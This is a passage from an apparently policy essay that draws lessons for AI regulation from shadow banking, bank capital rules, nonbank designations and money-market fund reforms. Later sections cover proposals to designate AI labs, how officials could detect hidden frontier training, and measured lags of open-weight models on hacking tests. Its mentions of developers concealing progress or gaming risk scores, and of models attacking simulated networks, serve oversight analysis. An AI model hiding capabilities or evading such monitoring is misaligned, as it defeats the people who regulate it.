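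The government replaced these promises with its own. Later in September it temporarily guaranteed investors' existing balances in participating money-market funds. The Federal Reserve lent to companies that issued commercial paper and to the dealers that borrowed through repo. It also helped investors borrow to buy asset-backed bonds, with smaller haircuts than frightened lenders would accept. Pozsar and colleagues conclude that these measures curbed the run, although large parts of shadow banking had already collapsed and several of its activities never recovered.

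The rescue of money-market funds protected investors who had never paid for insurance. Regulators later changed the rules for these funds, but Gorton and Metrick had warned in 2010 that the government could no longer credibly promise to let them fail. Investors who expected another rescue would accept a lower return than a fund's risks justified. The rescue therefore strengthened one of shadow banking's advantages over insured deposits just as regulators were preparing to require more capital from banks.

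## Whether tighter bank rules after 2008 moved lending to nonbanks

Tighter rules pushed some lending out of American banks. But nonbanks' share of lending had been growing for years before the rules changed, and companies that borrowed less from the largest banks turned to other banks.

In late 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, published the Basel III reforms. These raised capital requirements for all banks. Regulators also required the largest banks to hold additional capital, and American supervisors separately discouraged banks from lending to companies already deep in debt. These measures affected some banks more than others, so economists could compare how the banks behaved.

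### Corporate loans and an accident of rule-making

Large corporate loans are often syndicated, meaning that several lenders share one loan. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a confidential government register that tracks who owns each share of these loans, including shares that lenders have sold.

The nonbank share of American syndicated term loans, which provide a fixed sum for a set period, rose from about 20% in 1993 to about 70% in 2014. The increase accelerated between 2002 and 2006, before Basel III. By 2002 the largest nonbank investors were already collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which buy corporate loans and sell claims on the pool to investors.

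To isolate the effect of capital, the economists compared banks that owned shares of the same loan. Suppose two banks each own a tenth of a loan to an airline. If the bank that is short of capital sells its share and the other doesn't, bad news about the airline can't explain the difference. Across 97,238 yearly observations of loan shares from 2002 onwards, banks with less capital were more likely to sell, particularly when the loans were troubled and so required more capital. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, when the economists included data from 1993 to 2001, when lenders seldom traded these loans. Nonbanks held 23.1% of a loan on average, and their share was 3.25 percentage points higher when the banks in the syndicate had capital ratios 2.1 percentage points lower on average.

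Banks that are short of capital may differ from other banks in ways that also lead them to sell loans. Irani and colleagues therefore used a change in capital that was unrelated to corporate lending. It came from the American version of Basel III, which regulators proposed in June 2012.

The proposal was unexpectedly harsh on mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to fees for collecting homeowners' payments. Banks had been able to count these rights for up to 50% of their common equity, and the proposal cut this limit to 10%. This made a bank with a large mortgage-servicing business look short of capital, even if its corporate loans were no worse than other banks'. In the next quarter, banks with above-median servicing rights were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to sell a given share of a corporate loan. This was a large difference, since the average chance of a sale was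 about 2.5%.

Irani and colleagues also calculated each bank's total shortfall under the proposal, and found that a bank was about 0.4 percentage points more likely to sell for each extra percentage point of shortfall. They write that nonbanks' share of the affected loans rose by 9.5 percentage points for each point of extra capital required, but this seems to be a slip, since converting their estimate in the same way as their other results gives about 0.1 percentage points. Using servicing rights instead, they found that nonbanks' share rose about 0.6 percentage points more in syndicates with a heavily exposed bank.

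These results are good evidence that capital rules cause lending to move to nonbanks, but the amount that moved in that quarter was small. Banks could keep adjusting for years afterwards, so the long-run effect may have been much larger. A response to a 2012 proposal also can't explain nonbank growth that took place mostly before 2008.

### Which loans could move

The register also shows who replaced an American bank when it sold its share of a loan. These figures cover about 13,000 sales between 2002 and 2014 in which Irani and colleagues could match one seller to one buyer:

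| Buyer | Term loans | Credit lines |
|---|---|---|
| American banks | 25.8% | 87.3% |
| Foreign banks | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| CLOs | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| Mutual funds | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Other buyers, nearly all nonbanks | 19.0% | 5.8% |

A credit line is a promise to lend whenever the borrower asks, so the lender must be able to find cash at short notice. Banks can do this more easily than nonbanks, possibly because of their government guarantees, and they bought about 92% of the credit-line shares that other banks sold. They also bought nearly half of the shares in smaller term loans, where outsiders know less about the borrower, but only about a fifth of those in larger ones. The bank that arranged a loan almost never sold its share.

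So the same rule can move one product to nonbanks easily and another hardly at all. AI work may be similar, since a customer that relies on a large developer to run, monitor and repair a model has more trouble switching than one that only needs the weights.

### Mortgages: separating rules from technology

Nonbank lenders' share of new American home loans doubled between 2007 and 2015. Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru attributed up to 55% of this growth to regulatory arbitrage and another 35% to better technology, such as online applications. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* reports these estimates from their May 2017 draft.

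Dividing the growth of nonbank lending between tighter bank rules and technology depends on estimating how the market would have developed without the rules, which nobody could observe. The two causes also overlap. An online lender might enter a town because the local banks have pulled back, then win customers because its website is quicker. An economist has to decide how much of the lender's growth to attribute to each cause.

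Nonbanks also needed someone to take on the loans they made. According to Chicago Booth, the online lenders relied almost entirely on support from the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A strict bank rule might have moved much less lending to nonbanks if they had needed to finance the loans themselves.

In a later paper, originally titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions in the market where lenders resell mortgages affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did. Their example is quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds on a huge scale. They conclude that anyone assessing a rule for banks has to consider how banks and shadow banks respond to each other. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since regulation could explain much of the nonbanks' growth in those years while other policies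 have a larger effect on lending in general.

Similar shifts have occurred elsewhere. Irani and colleagues cite research by de Roure, Pelizzon and Thakor on Germany, where stricter capital requirements moved some consumer lending from banks to online platforms that match borrowers with individual lenders. In the United States, a law that restricted credit-card issuers led some people to borrow from consumer finance companies instead. But Neuhann and Saidi argue that looser rules also helped nonbanks grow in corporate lending, by letting banks enter more kinds of business.

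### Guidance that worked only after officials explained it

In 2013 American supervisors issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, or lending to companies that already have a lot of debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors clarified it in 2014. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

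This timing fits Goodhart's argument, since little business moved until the guidance began to restrict what banks did. It also suggests that little migration in the first year of a new AI law is weak evidence that the law causes none. For example, developers covered by the California and New York laws may see no reason to rearrange their internal work until an official tells them what using a model "extensively" means.

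Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, which is a reason not to assume that work becomes more dangerous as soon as it leaves a supervised firm.

However, the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending, though they could have used the money for other things. If they did use it for leveraged lending, supervisors stopped banks from making some risky loans directly, but the banks then helped finance those loans through the nonbanks.

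### The surcharge on the largest banks

The capital surcharge on global systemically important banks (GSIBs) is the closest financial parallel to rules for a few named AI developers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, created the framework that identifies these banks, which must hold more capital than others. Banks without the surcharge can therefore lend slightly more cheaply.

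Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), in *GSIB surcharges and bank lending*, used supervisory data on American corporate loans to compare banks with different surcharges. Banks with higher surcharges reduced their loan commitments relative to other banks, but their borrowers switched to other banks, so the companies' total debt didn't fall. The economists found no effect on the real economy.

The surcharge therefore moved lending without reducing it, which fits the migration argument. But the replacement lenders were other banks, with their own capital requirements and supervisors, so the study doesn't show that lending moved to nonbanks.

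AI oversight has little like this second tier. A company that leaves one of the largest banks can borrow from a smaller bank that is still closely regulated, but a customer who leaves a frontier developer may go to one that no frontier law covers. The study makes it more believable that AI customers would find other suppliers, but it gives no similar reassurance that supervisors could still see those suppliers. Lawmakers could reduce this difference by giving the next tier of developers lighter duties, such as registration and incident reporting.

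The surcharged banks also lowered their estimates of how risky their borrowers were. They may have moved towards safer companies or rated the same companies as less risky. *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending* (Behn and Schramm, 2020) provides evidence for the first explanation. It compared syndicated lending by affected and unaffected banks before and after the GSIB reforms, and found no effect on the overall supply of credit but a substantial fall in the riskiness of the affected banks' borrowers and loans. If these banks were more important to the financial system than the lenders that replaced them, this is roughly what regulators wanted.

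*GSIB status and corporate lending* finds that designation as a global systemically important bank reduced the supply of syndicated loans to risky companies by 8%. Those companies' assets, investment and sales also grew more slowly than those of similar companies that borrowed from other banks. The paper uses the *Financial Times*'s publication of a leaked and only partly accurate list of the banks due for designation.

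So some borrowers seem to have lost out, which could be true even if total lending hardly changed. If risky companies accounted for a tenth of corporate lending and borrowed 8% less, total lending would fall by only 0.8%, which a study of the whole market could easily miss. The studies also cover different samples, and Favara and colleagues looked only at the United States.

If AI followed a similar pattern, most customers would carry on as before, while a few with risky projects would struggle to find a supplier. Whether that is good or bad depends on the projects. A risky company may have a good business plan and deserve a loan, but the public benefits if nobody will help someone build a weapon.

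The international study attributes its results to stricter supervision, not to the surcharge. The leveraged-lending guidance also had its main effect on closely supervised banks. Together these findings suggest that close supervision may change a firm's behaviour more than a modest extra cost does. The banking evidence is therefore more relevant to proposals to supervise AI developers closely than to today's disclosure laws.

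### Where the risk ended up

Before 2008, banks had moved loans into conduits but promised to cover most of the losses. The loan sales that Irani and colleagues studied instead went to unaffiliated buyers, so the risk legally left the bank. The economists found only very weak evidence that banks short of capital passed loans to nonbanks in their own corporate groups.

When a bank sells a loan, some of the risk may return if the buyer borrows from a bank. Suppose a bank sells a $100 million loan to a fund and lends the fund $60 million to buy it. If the borrower repays only $70 million, the fund's investors lose $30 million and the bank gets its $60 million back. If the borrower repays only $50 million, the bank loses $10 million. The bank is safer than when it owned the whole loan, but it now depends on the fund to judge the borrower and keep accurate records.

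The 2008 crisis gives some evidence of how nonbank owners of loans behave under pressure. Irani and colleagues took the syndicated loans outstanding at the end of 2006 and followed them through 2008. Loans with more nonbank funding shrank more and were less likely to survive, and the companies that had relied on them didn't replace the lost credit with other syndicated loans. These loans also fell further in price, with a typical difference in nonbank funding accounting for about 19% of the average fall.

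These are associations. The economists adjusted for differences between loan contracts, but nonbanks may still have bought loans that were more vulnerable to begin with. The economists also do not conclude that nonbanks were bad for the economy overall, since nonbanks might have helped companies in ways the study didn't measure.

The damage depended heavily on how nonbanks funded themselves. It was worst where the loans belonged to firms such as broker-dealers and hedge funds, whose funding could disappear quickly. Nonbanks with stable funding bought loans during the crisis, as did well-capitalised banks, but not enough to stop prices from falling.

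The best argument for private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it directly to companies, is that they can be less vulnerable to runs and losses than banks. Investors who have agreed to leave their money in a fund for several years can't start a run when they hear bad news. Such a fund can also finance far more of its lending with its owners' money than a bank does. A fund that pays for half its loans with investors' money can lose 10% of the loans' value without harming its creditors, while a bank with 8% capital would be insolvent after the same loss. Moving a risky loan from that bank to that fund could make the financial system safer, even though supervisors would know less about the loan.

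The argument is weaker for funds that let investors withdraw every few months or that depend on bank credit lines. If many funds draw on their credit lines at once, the banks must find the cash when it is scarce. Supervisors therefore need to know how each fund is financed, and they can learn part of this from the banks that lend to it.

Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 drew attention to the connections between banks and nonbank lenders. Tricolor sold used cars and lent to buyers with poor credit, and banks had financed much of that lending. First Brands made car parts and had borrowed from many kinds of lender. Creditors alleged that each company had promised the same collateral to more than one lender.

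Taken alone, these failures look like ordinary credit losses made worse by alleged fraud. They would suggest systemic danger if frightened lenders had then refused to finance sound companies, as repo lenders did in 2008 when they refused bonds unrelated to risky mortgages. But Tricolor shows how a bank can be exposed to thousands of borrowers it never assessed, through a lender whose records it has to trust.

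## Whether designating large nonbanks worked

A supervisor who can inspect only banks learns about nonbank lenders second-hand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave American regulators a way to supervise such companies directly. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, which can designate a nonbank for supervision by the Federal Reserve. The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. All four had shed the designation by the end of 2018, and the Council hasn't designated another since.

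Lawmakers might want a similar power over AI if risky work moved to a large developer that existing rules did not cover. The four cases show how companies respond to designation and how hard it is for officials to keep a designation in place.

### How the Council chooses a company

The Council can designate a company on either of two grounds, which it restates in the Federal Register (2026). One is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The other is that the company's activities could pose such a threat because of their nature, size, concentration or connections with other firms, even if the company isn't in distress. Two thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The Treasury Secretary must be among them, and so can block any designation.

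In its early years the Council began with a numerical screen, which its staff explain in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Methodologies Relating to Stage 1 Thresholds* (2015). A company needed at least $50 billion in assets and had to meet one of five other tests:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps on the company, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults
- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
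- $20 billion of debt
- assets of 15 times its equity
- short-term debt equal to 10% of its assets

A finance company with $60 billion of assets and $6 billion of equity has assets of only ten times its equity. It still meets the screen if it has borrowed $9 billion for less than a year, because that short-term debt is 15% of its assets. A firm that manages $1 trillion of other people's money but has $20 billion of assets on its own balance sheet does not meet the screen.

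The Council estimated that fewer than 50 companies met the thresholds, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*. Meeting them only led the Council to examine a company more closely, and it could also examine companies that did not meet them. By contrast, an AI developer that crosses a compute threshold usually takes on legal duties at once. The Council's method gave companies less to gain by staying just below a threshold, but officials had to justify every decision separately.

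### Four companies and four ways out

| Company | Designation | The Council's main concern | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | Its failure could force asset sales and hurt the many firms that dealt with it | The Council withdrew it in September 2017, after AIG had reduced its debt and derivatives |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | It relied heavily on short-term borrowing, including from money-market funds | The Council withdrew it in June 2016, after the company had sold most of its businesses |
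| Prudential | September 2013 | Customers might cash in policies together and force it to sell assets | The Council withdrew it in October 2018, after a new assessment |
| MetLife | December 2014 | Similar to Prudential, along with its dealings in financial markets | A judge struck it down in March 2016, and the government later dropped its appeal |

The first two were easy choices. AIG had needed a huge government rescue in 2008, and GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, had relied on federal guarantees for its debt. Nine members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council voted to designate GE Capital and none against, while the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not take part, according to the council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding General Electric Capital Corporation, Inc* (2013).

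The other two insurers, Prudential and MetLife, contested their designations. Prudential's passed with exactly the seven votes it needed, and the Council's insurance expert voted against both. A life insurance customer who leaves early often pays a charge and loses cover that may be expensive to replace, so a run on a life insurer seems less likely than a run on a bank. But the Council had some reason for concern, because some life insurance products worked much like savings accounts.

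Designation put companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but the Federal Reserve still had to write the stricter standards for each company. It did not approve GE Capital's standards until July 2015, two years after the designation. It proposed special standards for the insurers in 2016 but never finished them. So we can learn from the four cases about supervision and the prospect of strict rules, but very little about what those rules would have done.

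### The MetLife judgment

MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation. She objected to how the Council had reached its decision, but didn't rule that MetLife was safe.

The Council's 2012 guidance said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it assumed that distress had already happened and asked what would follow. The judge found that the Council had changed its approach without admitting or explaining the change. She also faulted it for not estimating the losses that other firms would suffer, and held that it should have considered what designation would cost MetLife, although the statute doesn't mention that cost explicitly.

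It seems reasonable to ask how likely a company is to fail before making it pay for stricter supervision, but nobody can measure that chance well, and the estimate can decide the whole case. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $2 trillion, and supervision would prevent it for $3 billion a year. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, supervision saves an expected $20 billion a year and is well worth the cost. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves an expected $2 billion a year and isn't. Before 2008, few people would have put AIG's chance of failure as high as 1%.

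The Council appealed but dropped the appeal after the change of administration, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. An AI regulator would find the same demand even harder to meet, because it would have no comparable past disasters to use in estimating the probability of a new one.

### What GE Capital did to lose the label

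GE Capital provides the best evidence that designation can change a company's behaviour. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and seek an end to the designation. The Federal Reserve adjusted its new standards to these plans, according to governor Tarullo's memo *Draft final order to apply enhanced prudential standards to General Electric Capital* (2015). In his opening statement on the order, he said the Federal Reserve was still legally obliged to impose standards on GE Capital, even though it was shrinking.

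On 31 March 2016, GE Capital asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council to withdraw the designation, and the Council agreed on 28 June. By then the company had cut its assets by more than half and sharply reduced its short-term borrowing, which had been one of the Council's main worries. In *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*, Lofchie quotes Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew calling designation "a two-way process".

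It is unclear how much of this was due to the designation. GE Capital had been shrinking since the crisis, when investors learned how quickly its funding could disappear, and shareholders wanted General Electric to focus on making engines and turbines. Buyers were also paying good prices for loans in 2015. But the timing and the company's own statements make it hard to believe the designation had no effect.

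Prudential was also designated but didn't shrink. Life insurance was its main business, whereas lending was a sideline for General Electric, which could sell most of it and remain a large industrial company. The evidence from MetLife is mixed. The company announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its American retail business, partly because of regulation, but it went ahead in 2017 even though the judge had removed its designation.

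Much of GE Capital's business went to banks. Wells Fargo bought about $30 billion of commercial loans and leases, Capital One bought loans to health-care companies, and Goldman Sachs took over online deposits. General Electric also spun off its American store-card business as Synchrony Financial, which owns a bank and is itself supervised by the Federal Reserve. Other parts went to nonbanks. Blackstone, an investment firm, bought much of the property portfolio, and Canada's national pension fund manager paid $12 billion for Antares, which lends to companies owned by private-equity firms and has since become a large private-credit lender.

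So some lending did leave the Federal Reserve's oversight, but that didn't necessarily make it riskier. The Council had worried about how GE Capital funded its loans, and a buyer with insured deposits or long-term pension money could fund them more safely.

### Firms first or activities first

Critics of the Council's 2012 guidance pointed out that if the Council designated individual companies, their rivals could go on selling the same products without the extra costs. This is Goodhart's boundary problem again, with the Council drawing the boundary around one company at a time.

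In 2014 the Council shifted from considering whether to designate asset managers to reviewing their products and activities. In December 2019 it adopted guidance that made this its general approach. It would first look for risky activities across the market and ask the relevant regulators to deal with them, and would designate a company only if that wasn't enough. It would also estimate the company's likelihood of distress and make sure that the benefits of designation justified the costs.

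The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which took effect in January 2024, dropped all three commitments. On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose bringing them back. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the guidance has changed with administrations.

The 2026 proposal would also raise the standard for a threat. The Council would have to expect "severe damage" to the broader economy, whereas its 2023 framework referred to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The Council would first tell a company under review how it could reduce the danger, and would expect material risks to be gone within 180 days. A company could therefore make changes like GE Capital's without being designated. When estimating costs, the Council would consider how far other firms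 would replace services that the company cut back. Officials would therefore have to think about migration, though mainly to protect the supply of credit. If an unregulated lender would replace a regulated one, that could count in favour of designation.

An activities-first approach needs a regulator with power over the activity. If that regulator does too little, the Council can publish a recommendation, but the regulator doesn't have to follow it. If no regulator exists, the Council can ask Congress for a law. No American agency has general authority over how companies develop frontier models, so officials taking this approach to AI would often have no regulator to send the problem to.

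The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomes the proposal. The institute represents investment funds, which have an interest in making designation rarer.

At its July 2026 meeting, the Council discussed public comments on the proposal and was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Council ended its next meeting, on 29 September, by voting on the minutes and a $9.3 million budget, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

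Changing the guidance has made less difference than one would expect from the arguments about it. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) covers December 2019 to July 2024, which includes both the 2019 and the 2023 guidance. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's committee on designations was supposed to meet every quarter but never did, because the Council selected no company for designation. The inspectors didn't treat this as a failure, since other committees continued to monitor risks and member agencies said the Council could still do its job. They suggested requiring the committee to meet only when a company was under detailed review.

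The threat of designation could still make companies more careful if they believe officials might carry it out. But after more than a decade without a new designation, a company's lawyers could reasonably tell its directors not to worry much about it.

### What happened when regulators changed the rules for every money-market fund

Regulators dealt with money-market funds by changing the rules for the whole industry instead of deciding which funds were important enough to designate. In 2012, after the SEC failed to agree on reforms, the Council proposed recommendations to it, and the SEC changed the rules in 2014.

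Under the new rules, institutional prime funds, which hold private companies' debt, could no longer promise a fixed price of $1 a share. That promise had caused serious trouble at the Reserve Primary Fund in 2008. The SEC also let a fund charge investors a fee for leaving, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, if its "weekly liquid assets", which it can turn into cash within about a week, fell below 30% of the total. The power to stop withdrawals was meant to slow a run.

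By the time the main changes took effect in October 2016, investors had moved about $1 trillion from prime funds to funds that hold government debt. The government funds were safer, and the SEC regulated them too.

The 30% line later caused trouble. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, of which $4 billion is liquid. If investors withdraw $1.5 billion and the fund pays them from its liquid assets, it has $2.5 billion of liquid assets out of $8.5 billion, or about 29%, and is now allowed to stop withdrawals. An investor who expects this wants to leave while the share is still 31%, even if she trusts the fund's investments. The more investors who leave early for this reason, the sooner the fund crosses the line.

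In March 2020, investors frightened by the pandemic withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime money market funds within two weeks. The run eased only after the Federal Reserve stepped in to support the funds. SEC rules allowed a fund to suspend withdrawals if its liquid assets fell below a set threshold. No fund did so, but the SEC later concluded that the rule had given investors a reason to leave early. The rule can't explain the whole run, because prime funds had also suffered one in 2008, before the threshold existed.

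In 2023 the SEC removed the funds' power to stop withdrawals in this way and ended the link between the 30% line and fees. It raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. It also required institutional prime funds to charge departing investors a fee when daily net withdrawals exceeded 5% of assets, unless the withdrawals cost the fund very little. Investors who leave during a rush now pay more of the costs they impose on the fund, so they gain less from leaving first.

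By regulating the whole industry, the SEC avoided a separate argument over each fund and left no similar fund outside the rules to attract customers. But it also imposed the same mistake on every prime fund and took nine years to correct it.

Mehta worries about a similar effect in AI. If strict duties begin only when a model reaches a certain capability, a developer has a reason to conceal its progress or hurry to reach that capability before the rules tighten. He would increase requirements gradually and base them partly on past measurements, but a dangerous test result could still trigger tighter controls at once.

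### Designating AI models and laboratories

The European Commission can already designate models below the AI Act's compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

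This lets officials respond to a small model that is unusually capable without lowering the threshold for everyone. The user count helps mainly with popular models, which officials are likely to know about already. If a laboratory trains a specialised biology model for six customers, the Commission could consider the model's capabilities only after somebody told it that the model existed. The decision also applies to a model, not the whole company, so an improved successor might need another.

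Mehta calls this the closest precedent for his proposed "Systemically Important AI Institution". Officials would designate a laboratory if its capabilities, its concentration of computing power or other companies' dependence on it meant its failure or compromise would have serious consequences across the AI sector. He would also include major computing providers. The strictness of the safeguards would depend on the laboratory's total footprint, regardless of which models it was running.

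To decide how much protection an internal model needs, Mehta multiplies its training computation by two scores between 0 and 1, one for autonomy (how independently the model can act) and one for reach (how many systems and users it could affect). A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.4 for reach would have an "Effective Compute-at-Risk" of 2 × 10²⁵. Models with higher figures would be subject to measures such as stronger network isolation, slower deployment and more independent audits. A fully isolated model would have a figure near zero, so he sets a minimum reach score for the most capable models.

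He also counts the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to testers who are independent or have better access. On his illustrative scale, 1,000 hours of testing count in full if testers have full access to the model's internals, but as only 200 hours if they use an ordinary public connection. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor testing or inconsistent behaviour would lead to stricter safeguards.

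A laboratory could manipulate these figures. If it persuaded officials that the model's reach was 0.2 instead of 0.4, its Compute-at-Risk would halve. Banks have similarly chosen favourable assumptions for their own risk calculations. The latest Basel rules set a floor to limit this. If a bank's own method produces $50 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard method produces $100 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion. For AI, Mehta suggests standard scoring tables to serve the same purpose, along with outside audits.

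He admits that the comparison with banking fails in several places, and the history of designation shows why these matter. The Council could start with published accounts, in which assets have to equal debts plus equity, so an auditor can check one side against the other. Auditors have no comparable way to check a claim about a model's capabilities. A company's trading partners also constantly reprice its financial risk, and the Council's screen used credit default swaps. AI laboratories have no equivalent market price for danger. That may matter less than it seems, because investors badly underpriced the risk in conduits until August 2007.

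Speed is a bigger difference. Mehta says that AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years. The Federal Reserve needed two years to set GE Capital's standards, and the dispute over MetLife lasted about three. The Council now proposes to allow 180 days for voluntary changes, but even in that time a laboratory could replace the model that worried officials. Central banks can also repair some regulatory mistakes with money, as the Federal Reserve did for prime funds in March 2020. AI officials would have no such backstop.

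Because of these differences, he accepts that borrowed ratios and tiers could create false assurance. He would treat the scores as estimates and test them in exercises before relying on them. That is sensible, but it means a legislature couldn't yet put the numbers into law with much confidence. He proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, and neither of the agencies he suggests for it can make developers report incidents. GE Capital was responding to a regulator that could impose costly standards, so a voluntary label would probably have much less effect.

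Mehta also wants courts to be able to review designations and the scheme to lapse unless legislators renew it. Both measures would protect developers against officials who abused their power. They would also give a wealthy laboratory the same chance MetLife had to win in court or wait for a friendlier government.

If the label had legal force, a laboratory might try to lose it as GE Capital did, by selling the parts that worried officials. Selling a loan could make it safer, because the danger lay largely in how GE Capital had funded it. But a dangerous model would be just as capable after a sale, and the buyer might have weaker security and no legal duties. An AI designation law would therefore need to let officials approve the buyer, or apply the duties to whoever owns the model.

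## Whether dangerous AI can be developed out of sight

Duties that pass to a model's buyer are useful only if officials know that the model and the buyer exist. The chance that either escapes notice depends on the developer's aim. Reaching a new capability first currently requires data centres that anyone with satellite images can find. Reproducing an existing capability requires far less computing power, and the amount needed keeps falling.

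### Reaching a new capability first

In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, whose computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The next two largest were Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, at about 824. These figures come from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

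Frontier data centers cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a developer who wants to stay ahead can't rely on a data center built last year.

Epoch AI finds the sites through company announcements, news reports and its earlier research, then studies satellite images and building permits. It can often estimate a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. If it knows the number and type of chips inside, it can make a more reliable estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. About 80% of the time, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so New Carlisle's real capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. That range is wide, but the site is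 still clearly a large data center. Construction also gives some warning, although the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Outsiders can see the largest data centers this way, but they can't account for most AI chips. The ranking generally includes only sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI says that smaller ones are harder to find and together use a lot of power. In *Largest AI Data Center*, it estimates that its dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, equivalent to 5.2 million Nvidia H100 chips out of 20.2 million. It doubts that it has missed many sites larger than the ones it lists.

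A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer needs one of the biggest data centres. Epoch AI puts an H100's speed at about 2 quadrillion operations a second, half the figure Appenzeller used, because its figure excludes the gain from a hardware shortcut. If the chips average a third of that speed, a 100-day run needs about 17,500 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, they would draw about 25 megawatts, a quarter of the power a site normally needs to be included in the ranking. If the trend holds, the largest site in late 2026 will have the equivalent of roughly a million H100s and could finish the same run in under two days.

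Satellite images are therefore good evidence of who could attempt the most ambitious training runs, but not of what anyone is training. A data centre with 500 megawatts of cooling looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and Epoch AI warns that a site may split its chips among many jobs. A well-known developer using a data centre in plain view is probably the one best placed to reach a dangerous capability without outsiders noticing.

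New methods can also produce new capabilities, as when OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length. A small team could unexpectedly find the next such method. It would be unlikely to stay ahead for long, though, because a developer with a hundred times as many chips could usually do more with the same idea and might find it independently.

### How long the leaders have a capability to themselves

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on how quickly AI capabilities can be reproduced. Researchers can test them against earlier closed models and count how many months they took to reach the same scores.

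Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

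The result depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, so on a simple comparison of scores, Kimi K2.5 was nearly six months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points, and a difference of 1.8 could be chance. Epoch AI's main method counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated repetitions. If the model must instead have the higher score, the average delay grows to six months.

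Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap may be longer than six months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. And the leading companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those out. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

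How far behind a model appears can depend on the choice of tests. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model looked about two months behind the leaders on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. It was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which included tests that developers couldn't have practised on.

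The delay in the skills that worry governments most can be longer or shorter than a general index shows, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking separately in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

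AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or a website. It did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it comes from fewer tests and can't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

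Later measurements give a similar range:

| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
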